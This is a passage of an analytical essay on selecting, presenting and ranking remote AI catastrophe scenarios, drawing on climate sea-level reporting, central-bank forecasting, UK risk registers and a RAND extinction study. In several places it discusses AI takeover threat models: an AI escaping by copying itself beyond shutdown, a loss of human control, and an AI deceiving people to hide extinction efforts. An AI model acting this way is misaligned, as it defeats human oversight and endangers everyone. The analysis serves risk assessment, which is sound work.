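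The easiest test to apply is whether someone can describe a causal path to the harm. Chin starts each path with a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, followed by an event and a consequence. For scenario B, the hazard is an AI model with biological capabilities, the event is the release of a disease agent, and the consequence is mass illness and death. Chin then draws a flowchart with the other conditions that have to hold. The test excludes claims of harm that don't explain how the harm would happen. A path also helps readers who want to prevent the harm, since every step is a place to intervene.

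A fluent writer can supply a path to almost any scenario, even the one in which an AI cools the planet to make computers faster and people freeze. The test also fits sudden disasters better than slow ones. Scenario C, for example, has no obvious event for the middle of the chain, though Chin does map a gradual loss of control.

A stricter test is whether the scenario is consistent with existing knowledge. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz examines, with climate change in mind, how to justify the claim that an event is possible, including the claim that it is the worst possible. He separates possibilities shown to be consistent with existing knowledge from possibilities that nobody has refuted.

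This distinction divides the institute's list. Stuxnet wrecked real centrifuges, which shows that the central step of scenario A, malicious software disabling physical infrastructure, is possible. Nobody has shown whether an AI system with the abilities scenario D requires can exist. The same is true of the planet-cooling AI. Chips work better when they are cool, but nobody knows whether any system could cool a planet, or would do so rather than move its computers somewhere cold.

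Even for scenario A, the institute would have to show that all the steps can happen together, not just that each one is possible. A group might have the people and money to shut down any one country's grid, but not five at once. Showing that the steps can happen together is much harder, and for most AI catastrophes, nobody has done it.

A list limited to scenarios that someone has shown to be possible would leave out nearly everything without a precedent, including much of what worries people about advanced AI, but a list of every scenario that nobody has refuted would be endless. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, warns that people who reason from possibilities tend to neglect relevant ones and underestimate the full range of uncertainty. An author who lists only demonstrated possibilities and treats the list as complete makes both mistakes. She would do better to include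 some scenarios of both kinds and label each one as demonstrated or merely unrefuted.

Giving a range of probabilities doesn't avoid the question of what is possible. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019), who applied possibilistic reasoning to the worst cases of climate change, notes that imprecise probabilities require credible upper and lower bounds on what could happen, including the worst case. An author who wants to bound the harm from AI must therefore first decide what the worst possible outcome is.

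The most lenient test admits a scenario unless someone can show that it is impossible. A scenario can therefore pass because it is vague or because nobody has tried to refute it. Nobody can refute "an unknown technology invented by AI kills everyone", for example, since it contains nothing to check. An author can exclude vague scenarios by first requiring a causal path, but someone has to try to refute the others. A team at the RAND Corporation has published a rare example of such an attempt.

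### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes a study he proposed and carried out with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could succeed rather than whether it would try.

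They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Nuclear war probably wouldn't cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the warheads couldn't irradiate all the usable farmland. Some people would survive and could rebuild the population.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The death rate would have to exceed 99.9999 per cent to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of eight billion. The team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100 per cent, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities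 would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

Climate change also survived the test, but only if caused by industrial gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI only sped up the warming that people already cause, humans could move towards the poles. A few hundred megatons of the more potent gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The AI would have to organise their production without international monitors stopping it.

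Vermeer and his colleagues also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes: the goal of causing it, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after society had collapsed. They did not rule out extinction, but they replaced a vague fear with specific requirements that other people can check.

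Whether a scenario passes or fails depends on the harm being considered. Vermeer says that a nuclear war started by AI would be "cataclysmic", but it failed his test because the test was for extinction. It would easily qualify for a list of events that cause mass death, so citing his result to leave nuclear war off such a list would be a serious mistake.

Vermeer's study also considers only three routes, each separately, so its results don't cover an AI that combined them or used a technology nobody has invented. It isn't obvious whether combining routes would make an AI more or less dangerous. A nuclear war would leave fewer people for a pathogen to kill, but the survivors would be scattered and wary of strangers, which would make them harder to infect.

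The team chose not to estimate the likelihood of extinction. They had seen forecasts of between 0 and 10 per cent by 2100 and doubted that such figures help anyone make policy. But others discussed likelihood when they described the work. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) opens with the claim that AI is "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own, which answers a different question from the one Vermeer says his team asked.

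### The OECD and UK scenarios

Governments have mostly published sets of scenarios that cover the whole range of AI progress, without focusing on catastrophe. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote one such set, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In its four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios draw on published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolations of past trends.

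Hobbs and colleagues describe each future by scoring its AI systems on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. Scores run from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. If progress accelerates, seven abilities reach 5 by 2030 and the two robotic abilities reach 4. Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants of the main scenarios. The most extreme is superintelligence, in which AI systems match humans on the robotic abilities and exceed them on everything else.

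They used the lenient test, keeping all four scenarios and the variants because the evidence was "insufficient to discount" any of them. But they did look for evidence against them. Against accelerating progress, for instance, they cite a randomised trial in which AI assistants did not make expert programmers more productive, while noting that other studies found gains. Readers can therefore see what evidence failed to rule out each scenario, which merely calling it plausible would not show.

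Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities because they considered the uncertainties too great. But they asked the experts what they expected, and the answers matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. All the experts still considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, which for some included superintelligence by 2030. Readers can therefore learn roughly which scenarios the experts expected without being given a probability for any of them.

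The authors acknowledge that the set doesn't cover every plausible future. For example, AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop, which would mix two of the scenarios. The set also omits harm, which matters more to anyone interested in catastrophe. The scenarios describe what AI systems can do in 2030, but not what people or the systems themselves then do with those abilities. The fictional institute could use the four scenarios as values of a driver, but not as entries on its list. Scenario D needs something close to superintelligence, whereas people could come to depend on mediocre systems even if progress stalled.

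According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio was also one of the nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, and they thank the safety report's writing team for its input. Readers who find similar futures in both documents should therefore not count them as two independent judgements.

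The UK government had produced a similar set in 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* contains five scenarios for AI up to 2030, evidence on the critical uncertainties behind them, and the results of a public consultation on how people saw them. The scenarios were meant to help policymakers find a course of action that would hold up in a range of futures. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, warned that they were not predictions. Because the scenarios stop at 2030, the set would exclude a catastrophe that takes until 2035 to unfold, however plausible it was.

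GO-Science replaced its earlier scenarios after about three years because, as its *AI Scenarios 2030* explains, AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had all changed so much since 2023. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the five new scenarios range from slowing progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off in AI progress. GO-Science repeats that its scenarios are not predictions, but it also says that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030, which is a prediction. The quick replacement is a good reason to put a date on any list, because a scenario that nobody could refute in 2023 may be refutable now, and one that looked far-fetched then may now have a precedent.

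### What about the scenarios nobody listed?

An author who has dealt with every scenario on her list can conclude that the overall risk is low only if the list covers nearly all of the danger. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists pathways by which a misaligned AI system, meaning one that acts in ways its developer would find clearly objectionable, could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that each pathway is unlikely or that its safeguards would probably prevent the harm, and then argues explicitly that the list is sufficient.

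Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, disagreed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thinks the list is useful and even necessary, but that ruling out its entries does not rule out everything else. He compares the entries to test data in machine learning, which developers keep out of training because a system's high score on examples it has already seen is little evidence of how it will do on new ones. Anthropic thought explicitly about how to handle each listed pathway, so its success with them is little evidence about a pathway that nobody thought of.

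How much this matters depends on the safeguards. If a company stops each pathway with a measure designed for that pathway, nothing will stop an unlisted one, and Mowshowitz is right. But a general safeguard, such as the ability to reliably cut off a system's access to computers, will stop many pathways the developer never imagined. Anthropic could strengthen its case with a held-out test, in which outsiders invent new pathways after the safeguards are in place and the company checks how many are stopped. The outsiders might still share the company's blind spots.

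Outside reviewers do find gaps. Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, considered the danger that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. This possibility was overlooked even though it was a milder version of one already in the report. More exotic omissions are presumably harder to spot.

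A 2019 survey gives some idea of how incomplete experts consider their own lists of scenarios. The survey, which Martin draws on in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, asked researchers for the probabilities of five AI disaster scenarios and of "Other". The median probability for "Other" was 20 per cent. The researchers had little confidence in any of their answers, with a median of 2 on a seven-point scale, so the figure isn't very reliable. Their descriptions of "Other" were more useful, and included failures between automated systems, fragile infrastructure and the slow erosion of human values. Martin used these answers to draw up new categories, including one for societies that decay without any single disaster.

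The fictional institute could do the same without asking for probabilities. It could show its four scenarios to people who had no part in writing them and ask what is missing. These people shouldn't all work on AI safety, because lists of AI risks tend to repeat the same risks. Chin, who finds the coverage of such lists fairly subjective, chose three of his six risks because leading AI developers already test for them. If developers in turn use such lists to decide what to test for, a risk can stay on or off every list just out of habit.

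Chin's paper also suggests a more systematic search. He describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional and whether it comes from one AI system or from several interacting. The institute's scenarios A and B are deliberate attacks, C is a gradual surrender by many institutions, and D involves a single system. None of them is a sudden accident between several AI systems. Martin describes a scenario that could fill this gap, in which automated military systems miscalculate and countries slide into a war that none of them intended. It has a causal path, nobody has shown that it is impossible, and it would kill enough people to count as a catastrophe. If the institute leaves war out, perhaps because another team covers it, it should tell readers so. Otherwise they may assume that it considered such a war and found it implausible.

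## How can a remote scenario be kept apart from the central forecast?

Once the fictional institute has chosen its scenarios, it has to publish them alongside its central forecast. If it describes both in the same chapter and the same tone, readers may think it expects the pandemic too. Climate scientists face the same problem with sea level projections, and no other field has worked out a more detailed solution.

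### The dashed line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published the first part of its Sixth Assessment Report in 2021. Its *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, gives a "likely" range of sea-level rise for each of several emissions paths, which are assumptions about how much greenhouse gas people will release. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66 per cent, although experiments have found that many readers interpret such words differently. The rises below are measured from the average sea level of 1995–2014.

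| Emissions path | Likely rise by 2100 | Likely rise by 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.37–0.86 m |
| Low | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.46–0.99 m |
| Intermediate | 0.44–0.76 m | 0.66–1.33 m |
| Very high | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |

Allan and colleagues then add that a rise beyond these ranges, approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 on the very high path, "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". A dashed curve on their graph shows this possibility, reaching about twice the top of the likely range in 2100.

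These processes are mostly in Antarctica, where floating ice shelves hold back glaciers. If the shelves broke up early, the exposed ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight, and the retreat could cause further retreat. The full IPCC report presents this as a storyline, a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, and assigns it no probability.

The IPCC could more simply have stretched the likely range to 2 m or left the collapse out. Stretching the range would have implied that the IPCC knew how probable the collapse was, and leaving the collapse out might have led coastal planners to take 1.01 m as the upper limit. Local agencies usually simplify IPCC projections before using them, and the IPCC wanted the simplified versions to still include both the measurable and the unmeasurable uncertainty.

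However, the format doesn't show where between 1.01 and 2 m the ordinary bad outcomes end and the remote scenario begins. A likely range can leave up to 34 per cent of the probability outside it. If half of that lies above the range, a rise of more than 1.01 m on the very high path could have a probability of 17 per cent, which is too high to call remote. Allan and colleagues could give wider "very likely" ranges for temperature, but not for sea level, because the ice processes are so hard to predict.

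### Confidence is not likelihood

The IPCC rates how likely an outcome is and how confident it is in the finding on separate scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and reflects the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. Suppose a forecaster gives a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and gives a boxer the same chance of beating another when she has heard of neither. She should have very high confidence in the first estimate and very low confidence in the second, because one fact about the boxers could change the second to 90 per cent.

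The likely ranges for sea level have both a likelihood rating and a confidence rating, because confidence in them is medium. The rise of nearly 2 m has only a confidence rating, which is low. Low confidence means that the projection has weak support and could be wrong in either direction, not that the rise is improbable.

Allan and colleagues don't keep the two scales completely apart. They call the ice processes "low-likelihood, high-impact", which tells readers in words that they think the collapse improbable. The dashed curve also marks the 83rd percentile of projections that include those processes, so a reader who knows some statistics might infer a 17 per cent chance of something worse. That would follow only if emissions took the very high path and the projections were sound, and Allan and colleagues have little confidence in the projections.

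Confidence ratings are also easily dropped when a sentence is quoted. The climate blog RealClimate (2021) quoted the sentence about 2 m without the words "low confidence" and described it as a new high-end risk scenario. The quotation kept "cannot be ruled out" and the condition about very high emissions. An author who wants a caveat quoted should probably put it in the main clause, because people cut text in brackets first.

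### H++ and the Thames

British scientists had already published a sea-level scenario of this kind, called H++, in 2009. According to a government answer to the UK Parliament, the scientists assigned it no probability, but considered a rise of 0.93 to 1.9 m this century physically plausible and could not rule it out. They wanted people to think about the limits of adapting to sea-level rise.

The bottom of that range, 0.93 m, lies inside the range that the IPCC called likely in 2021 if emissions are very high. The comparison is rough, because H++ covered the seas around the UK and the IPCC's figure is a global average. Still, a planner who kept treating all of H++ as remote would have been mistaken, at least for very high emissions. A remote scenario can move into the central range without anyone rewriting it, so an author has to check the boundary whenever she updates her forecast.

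The Environment Agency wanted to protect London and the Thames estuary from flooding for a century, and planners used scenarios like H++ to decide what they might eventually have to build. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, report that the planners developed options in 2007 for a range of climate scenarios. The London Climate Change Partnership, in *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), lists four options: improving the existing Thames Barrier, adding land to store floodwater, building a new barrier, and building a barrier with locks so that boats could still pass when it closed more often.

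The worst case determined how drastic the options had to be. Planners had allowed for maximum water levels, which include storm surges, to rise by up to 4.2 m. The Met Office reduced this to 2.7 m after new research on ice and surges. In the same announcement, which also appeared on PreventionWeb, it concluded that a barrage to shut out the tide completely was unlikely to be needed this century. The importance of the change was clear without a probability for either figure.

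The Environment Agency and its partners published the resulting plan in 2012. As the agency explains in its ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan sets out several "pathways" instead of a single programme of works. Planners move along a pathway when a measurement crosses a threshold. For example, they will start raising the defences downstream of the barrier when the water level with a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any year at Southend is more than 5.24 m above the national reference level. They will raise the defences by 0.3 or 0.6 m, depending on the place.

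The plan therefore uses a precise probability for storm tides and none for the upper limit of sea-level rise. This is consistent because planners can estimate the frequency of storm tides from tide records, but there is only one Antarctic ice sheet and no one has observed it collapse.

### The National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), by contrast, attaches likelihoods to its worst cases. Published on 14 July, it is the public version of the government's assessment of national security risks and describes emergencies that businesses, charities and public bodies should prepare for.

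In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government defines a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes of the kind that flood-defence planners use H++ to consider. Officials then place each scenario in one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25. For instance, they put a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen in the 5 to 25 per cent band and give it the highest impact score, assuming that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms.

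With bands, officials don't have to choose between 8 and 12 per cent, but the risks still aren't fully comparable. The government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. An attack with a 4 per cent chance over two years goes into the 1 to 5 per cent band. If the chance stayed constant, it would be nearly 10 per cent over five years (1 − 0.96²·⁵), which is in the next band up. A reader who compares an attack with a flood on the same chart can therefore underestimate how likely the attack is.

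AI has no band of its own. The government classifies it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, rather than an "acute" event that requires an emergency response. It assesses chronic risks separately because, according to the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, their systemic and enduring nature makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. The analysis covers 26 such risks, and its entry on AI discusses biased decisions, fraud, cyber attacks, lost jobs and an arms race between countries. It also mentions that people could use AI to design biological weapons. The entry has no scenario in which people lose control of AI.

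In February 2026 someone in Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include such scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his written answer as a Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026) said that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and already treats AI as a chronic risk. He added that the government's technology department has its own AI risk register, which does include loss of control. In the July guide, AI is still a chronic risk, though officials now have to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The government gives the example of AI automating cyber attacks.

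Scenarios A and B on the institute's list, the attack on power grids and the pandemic, would fit into this system as acute risks that AI makes worse. Scenario C, the handover of decisions, is gradual and fits the chronic category. Scenario D, the escape, is harder to place. An AI system copying itself faster than anyone can shut it down would be a sudden emergency rather than a chronic risk, but the guide's list of the most significant risks contains nothing like it. Keeping a scenario apart is useful only if readers still see it, and a hospital manager who plans from the national register may never open the technology department's register.

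### The Bank of England drops its forecast

For years the Bank of England put expected and unexpected outcomes in one "fan chart", which showed the most likely path for inflation or growth surrounded by bands of decreasing probability. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and advised it to drop the charts and regularly publish alternative scenarios. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, he called the charts' conceptual foundations "weak" and noted that the public gives them little attention. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* adds that the fans had become wider as uncertainty grew.

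The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve of the review's recommendations but did not immediately decide what would replace the charts. Aikman and Barwell (2026) report that academics and market economists discussed the retirement of the fan chart at length, and summarize their reactions.

By February 2026 the Bank had a format close to the IPCC's. That month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) puts the central projection in one section and the alternative scenarios in the next. The Bank calls the projection a reasonable baseline for what most of its rate-setters expect, provided that neither persistent inflation nor weak demand becomes a serious problem. The scenarios show what could happen if either does.

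Then the war in Iran made energy prices very hard to predict. In the April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. In Scenario A, the energy shock is short, households cut their spending, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5 per cent before falling to just below 2 (Reuters, 2026). Scenario B is more serious, and Scenario C is severe. Taylor, one of the Bank's rate-setters, calls the decision unusual in the speech *Central reservations*. The only recent precedent was in May 2020, when the Bank replaced its forecast with a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

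Readers who see three scenarios in order of severity can easily take the middle one as the forecast. The rate-setters seem to have avoided this. In May, investingLive (2026) reported that Swati Dhingra thought interest rates were probably already high enough if Scenario B came about. Sarah Breeden thought that the Bank would have to act quickly, and possibly forcefully, if the conflict dragged on and inflation spread into wages and prices. Both made their conclusions conditional. But they had helped to produce the scenarios, and a journalist or a mortgage holder has less reason to be so careful.

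The July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brought back a central projection and described the risks to inflation as "tilted to the upside". None of the Bank's scenarios is remote or catastrophic in the sense that matters for AI, but they show an institution giving up its central forecast when it could no longer defend one, and returning to it three months later.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

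Climate scientists have also seen a remote scenario confused with the central forecast. Before they adopted the emissions paths in the table above, they used four others. The highest was RCP8.5, named for the extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It came from the high end of scenarios with no climate policy, but researchers often used it as the baseline for measuring the benefits of action. Journalists and many researchers called it "business as usual".

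In *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020), Hausfather and Peters objected to calling RCP8.5 "business as usual", because it had explored an unlikely, high-risk future. The scenario generally required people to burn five times as much coal by the end of the century. Hausfather and Peters thought the policies of the time would lead to about 3°C of warming. Allan and colleagues give a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C for the intermediate emissions path and 3.3 to 5.7°C for the very high emissions path, the successor to RCP8.5.

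In 2000 the IPCC published a large set of emissions scenarios without saying which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider warned in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers would have to guess the probabilities themselves, and that experts would guess better. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed. They argued that emissions depend on what people choose to do, so scientists cannot estimate their probability the way they estimate physical quantities, and that invented probabilities would only hide the uncertainty.

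The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction more than his remedy. Readers did supply the missing likelihood and got it badly wrong, but experts asked for a probability during the coal boom of the 2000s might well have overestimated the high-coal paths too. Hausfather and Peters corrected the mistake without a numerical probability, by asking researchers to label the path an unlikely worst case and to use more plausible paths beside it. If the path had carried that label from the start, it would have been much harder to describe it as "business as usual".

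The IPCC still does not assess how likely individual emissions paths are, as Allan and colleagues state. Their dashed line depends on two uncertainties, how the ice behaves and whether emissions follow the very high path, and they comment on the likelihood of only the first.

### Do worst cases need likelihoods beside them?

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argued that researchers had neglected how climate change could lead to the collapse of societies or even human extinction. It proposed a research programme on mass deaths, fragile societies and disasters that set off other disasters. It also argued that a sensible risk assessment has to include such outcomes even if they are unlikely.

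In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess and co-authors responded that climate research already relied too heavily on implausible emissions paths such as RCP8.5, and that anyone presenting a worst case should also make clear how plausible it is. They did not object to studying catastrophes. Kemp and co-authors replied that catastrophic risks were both neglected and plausible, and that high warming does not require the highest emissions.

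The two sides were partly counting different things. A study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 makes an extreme assumption about emissions but doesn't examine famine, war or collapse, so researchers could have written too many studies of that kind and too few about catastrophe. Kemp and co-authors also have a point that some of the warming projected for the very high emissions path could occur even if that path is implausible, because its very likely range overlaps with that of the intermediate path between 3.3 and 3.5°C.

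Burgess and co-authors are right about emissions, though. There is plenty of evidence about coal, energy prices and government policy, and an author who knows that an emissions path is unlikely should tell her readers. There is no comparable evidence for the later steps, such as whether simultaneous harvest failures would bring down governments, so a likelihood for them would be little better than a guess. As with scenario A, the sensible compromise is to state a likelihood for the steps that have evidence behind them and to admit that the others lack such evidence.

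### AI has no agreed centre

Much of the climate format would work for AI. The institute can put its remote scenarios in a separate chapter, state the assumptions behind each one, and rate the evidence separately from the likelihood. It can also repeat the word "remote" in every heading and caption, so that anyone who copies a single table also copies the warning.

The institute lacks a central range that most experts accept. Sea-level scientists can place a 2 m rise outside the likely range because they broadly agree on that range. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study would hardly call an AI catastrophe remote. One of its members might want scenario D moved into the chapter on what to expect, while a sceptic might want it deleted. The institute should therefore write "we do not expect this", because "this is unlikely" sounds like the finding of a whole field.

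It could also copy the IPCC's use of separate paths, replacing the emissions paths with the OECD's four scenarios for AI progress and giving a central expectation for each. Three of them might look like this over the institute's ten years.

| If AI progress | The institute expects | It reports separately, as remote |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Fraud, intrusions and job losses level off | A, B, and a version of C in which people depend on mediocre systems |
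| Continues | Fraud, intrusions and job losses grow, and institutions contain the accidents | A, B, C and D |
| Accelerates until AI far exceeds human abilities | Nothing it can defend | Nothing, because it has no central expectation to separate the scenarios from |

This arrangement makes some disagreements easier to see, since two people who dispute whether an escape is remote may be thinking of different rows. Physical models can turn an emissions path into a range in metres, but no such model exists for predicting the harm an AI system does from its abilities. The institute should therefore present its expectations in the middle column as judgements.

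One of the rows could also come to be treated as the baseline, as RCP8.5 was. The UK government wants its departments to use its five AI scenarios as a "shared baseline", according to Global Government Forum. Five different futures cannot all be the baseline in the usual sense, and an official who needs one for a cost estimate will be tempted to choose whichever is convenient. If the institute thinks one row is more likely than the others, it should say so in words before someone else picks the baseline.

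In the last row, the institute has no central forecast, like the Bank of England in April 2026. It could say so plainly and publish C and D beside futures in which very capable AI turns out well. The Bank had a central forecast again by July, but the institute may have to wait until very capable AI exists before it can make one.

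## How can scenarios be ranked without saying how likely they are?

The fictional institute has four remote scenarios in a chapter of their own, and it has to print them in some order. Readers will probably assume that the first one matters most. The institute can't sort them by probability times harm without assigning probabilities, but it can sort them by how bad they would be, whether anyone could undo them, how much effort it would take to prevent them, or how good the evidence for them is. It is hard to keep likelihood out of these rules, even though all four look independent of it.

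### Severity

Ranking by severity alone means putting the worst outcome first. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks risks this way. In August and September 2025, the Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and elsewhere about 33 global risks. About 1,100 of them scored the severity of the risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average scores. In the report, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

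Each expert also chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, with 4 per cent of the votes. This method ranks risks by likelihood without using probabilities, but it is crude, because a risk that everyone considered second most likely would get no votes.

The severity ranking can reflect likelihood, even though the World Economic Forum defines a global risk by the harm an event would do "if it occurs". The survey asked for the "likely impact" over two or ten years, so an expert who doubts that anything will happen within two years can reasonably give a low score. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th because the experts see its risks as "relatively distant", or as part of other risks such as war and disinformation.

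The ten-year ranking also seems to reflect likelihood. Pollution is in the top ten, while biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are not. Few people would consider pollution worse than a nuclear war, so the experts were presumably thinking about which was more likely. AI's rise from 30th to fifth is harder to interpret. Some experts may expect AI to be much more powerful in ten years, which would make its failures worse, and others may think that ten years leaves more time for something to go wrong.

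To rank by severity alone, the institute has to assume each scenario happens and compare the harm. If it counts deaths, the order is B, A, D, C. Scenario B, the pandemic, kills millions. Scenario A, the attack on power grids, probably kills fewer, because the power comes back within weeks. Scenario D, the escape, only "possibly" involves mass death, and scenario C, the handover of decisions, need not kill anyone.

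The word "possibly" makes D hard to rank, though. An AI system that nobody can shut down might kill more people than any pandemic, so if the institute counts the possible deaths in full, D moves from third place to first. If it discounts them, it is judging how likely they are. The institute could avoid that judgement by splitting D into two scenarios, one with mass death and one without.

### Irreversibility

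Ranking scenarios by deaths puts a permanent loss of human control at the bottom, which seems wrong to people who worry about the long term. A society that loses a million people can rebuild and prepare for the next disaster, but it may not be able to do either if it has permanently lost control of its own decisions.

Stix and co-authors judge a loss of control by its severity and its persistence, meaning how difficult the consequences are to interrupt. They call a loss of control "bounded" if it is severe but people can still interrupt it, and "strict" if it is both severe and persistent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises these categories.

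*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) orders outcomes of every kind in a similar way, from a global catastrophe that kills more than a billion people, through the collapse of civilisation and human extinction, to the end of all life on Earth. Survivors might rebuild after a collapse, and another species might eventually build a civilisation after human extinction, but the end of all life would rule out both.

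Under this rule, C and D tie for first because the institute describes both as permanent. B comes next, since a pandemic could leave societies weaker for decades, and A comes last.

Judging whether people could recover from something that has never happened requires a forecast. Turchin and Denkenberger assume at least a 1 per cent chance that a global catastrophe leads to human extinction, and a 10 per cent chance that the collapse of civilisation becomes an existential catastrophe. An author who wants to avoid such numbers can list what a recovery would require. To recover from C, for example, people would need staff who still know how to run hospitals and power grids without AI. The institute can check how many such staff there are now, and whether the number is falling.

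An author can also move a scenario to the top of the ranking by calling its outcome permanent. A version of C in which people regain control after twenty years is no less plausible than the one on the institute's list, but would rank well below it. If the institute ranks by irreversibility, it should explain what would stop people from reversing each outcome.

### The response required

Turchin and Denkenberger wanted something like the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. They proposed six colours and matched each to a level of response from earlier work on extinction risks.

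| Colour | Size of risk | Response | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Theoretical | Do nothing | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | Small | Minor tax incentives and programmes | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | Medium | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax, and public investment | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption |
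| Orange | Serious | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | High | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | 10–100% | AI that nobody can control |
| Purple | Immediate | A war footing, with the economy organised around survival | Imminent | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962 |

For a risk such as an asteroid impact, the probability determines the colour, though scientists can adjust the colour for other factors, such as urgency. Turchin and Denkenberger think the probability is unknown for AI. In a forum post about their paper, they propose that a group of experts instead decide how much prevention the risk requires and announce the matching colour. They themselves rate AI red and synthetic biology orange.

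A colour like this is more useful to a government than a bare claim that something is possible, because it comes with a proposed response. But the experts probably need some idea of the likelihood to choose that response. Hardly anyone would accept rationing to prevent a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, so an expert who calls AI red must think a catastrophe is much more likely than that.

Turchin and Denkenberger reply that prevention rarely depends on the exact probability. They argue that people would need to do nearly the same thing whether an asteroid had a 5 per cent or a 25 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. That is reasonable, but on their scale 5 per cent is orange and 25 per cent is red, and those colours call for quite different responses, a Manhattan Project and rationing. The exact probability therefore matters much more near the boundary between two colours than in the middle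 of one.

The colours can also mislead a reader about likelihood. Elsewhere in the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger put AI that does not share human goals in a row for risks with a 1 to 10 per cent chance over the next century, if nobody tries to prevent them. But AI is coloured red, and a reader who looks up red will find 10 to 100 per cent. They presumably rate such an AI above other risks of similar likelihood because they think it could destroy all life on Earth. White can mislead in the opposite direction, because it includes the Sun becoming a red giant, which is practically certain but too far away to justify any spending.

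The institute can rank the scenarios by the responses they require and leave out the percentages. It might decide that preventing D requires strict government control over who may build the most powerful AI systems, which is a red response. Preventing B might take an orange response, such as a huge project to develop vaccines within weeks. For A and C, it might settle for yellow programmes that pay for spare grid equipment and keep people trained to work without AI. D would then rank first, B second, and A and C joint third. Someone who thought the grids needed rebuilding from scratch would move A up to orange, even if she agreed with the institute about everything else.

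### The quality of the evidence

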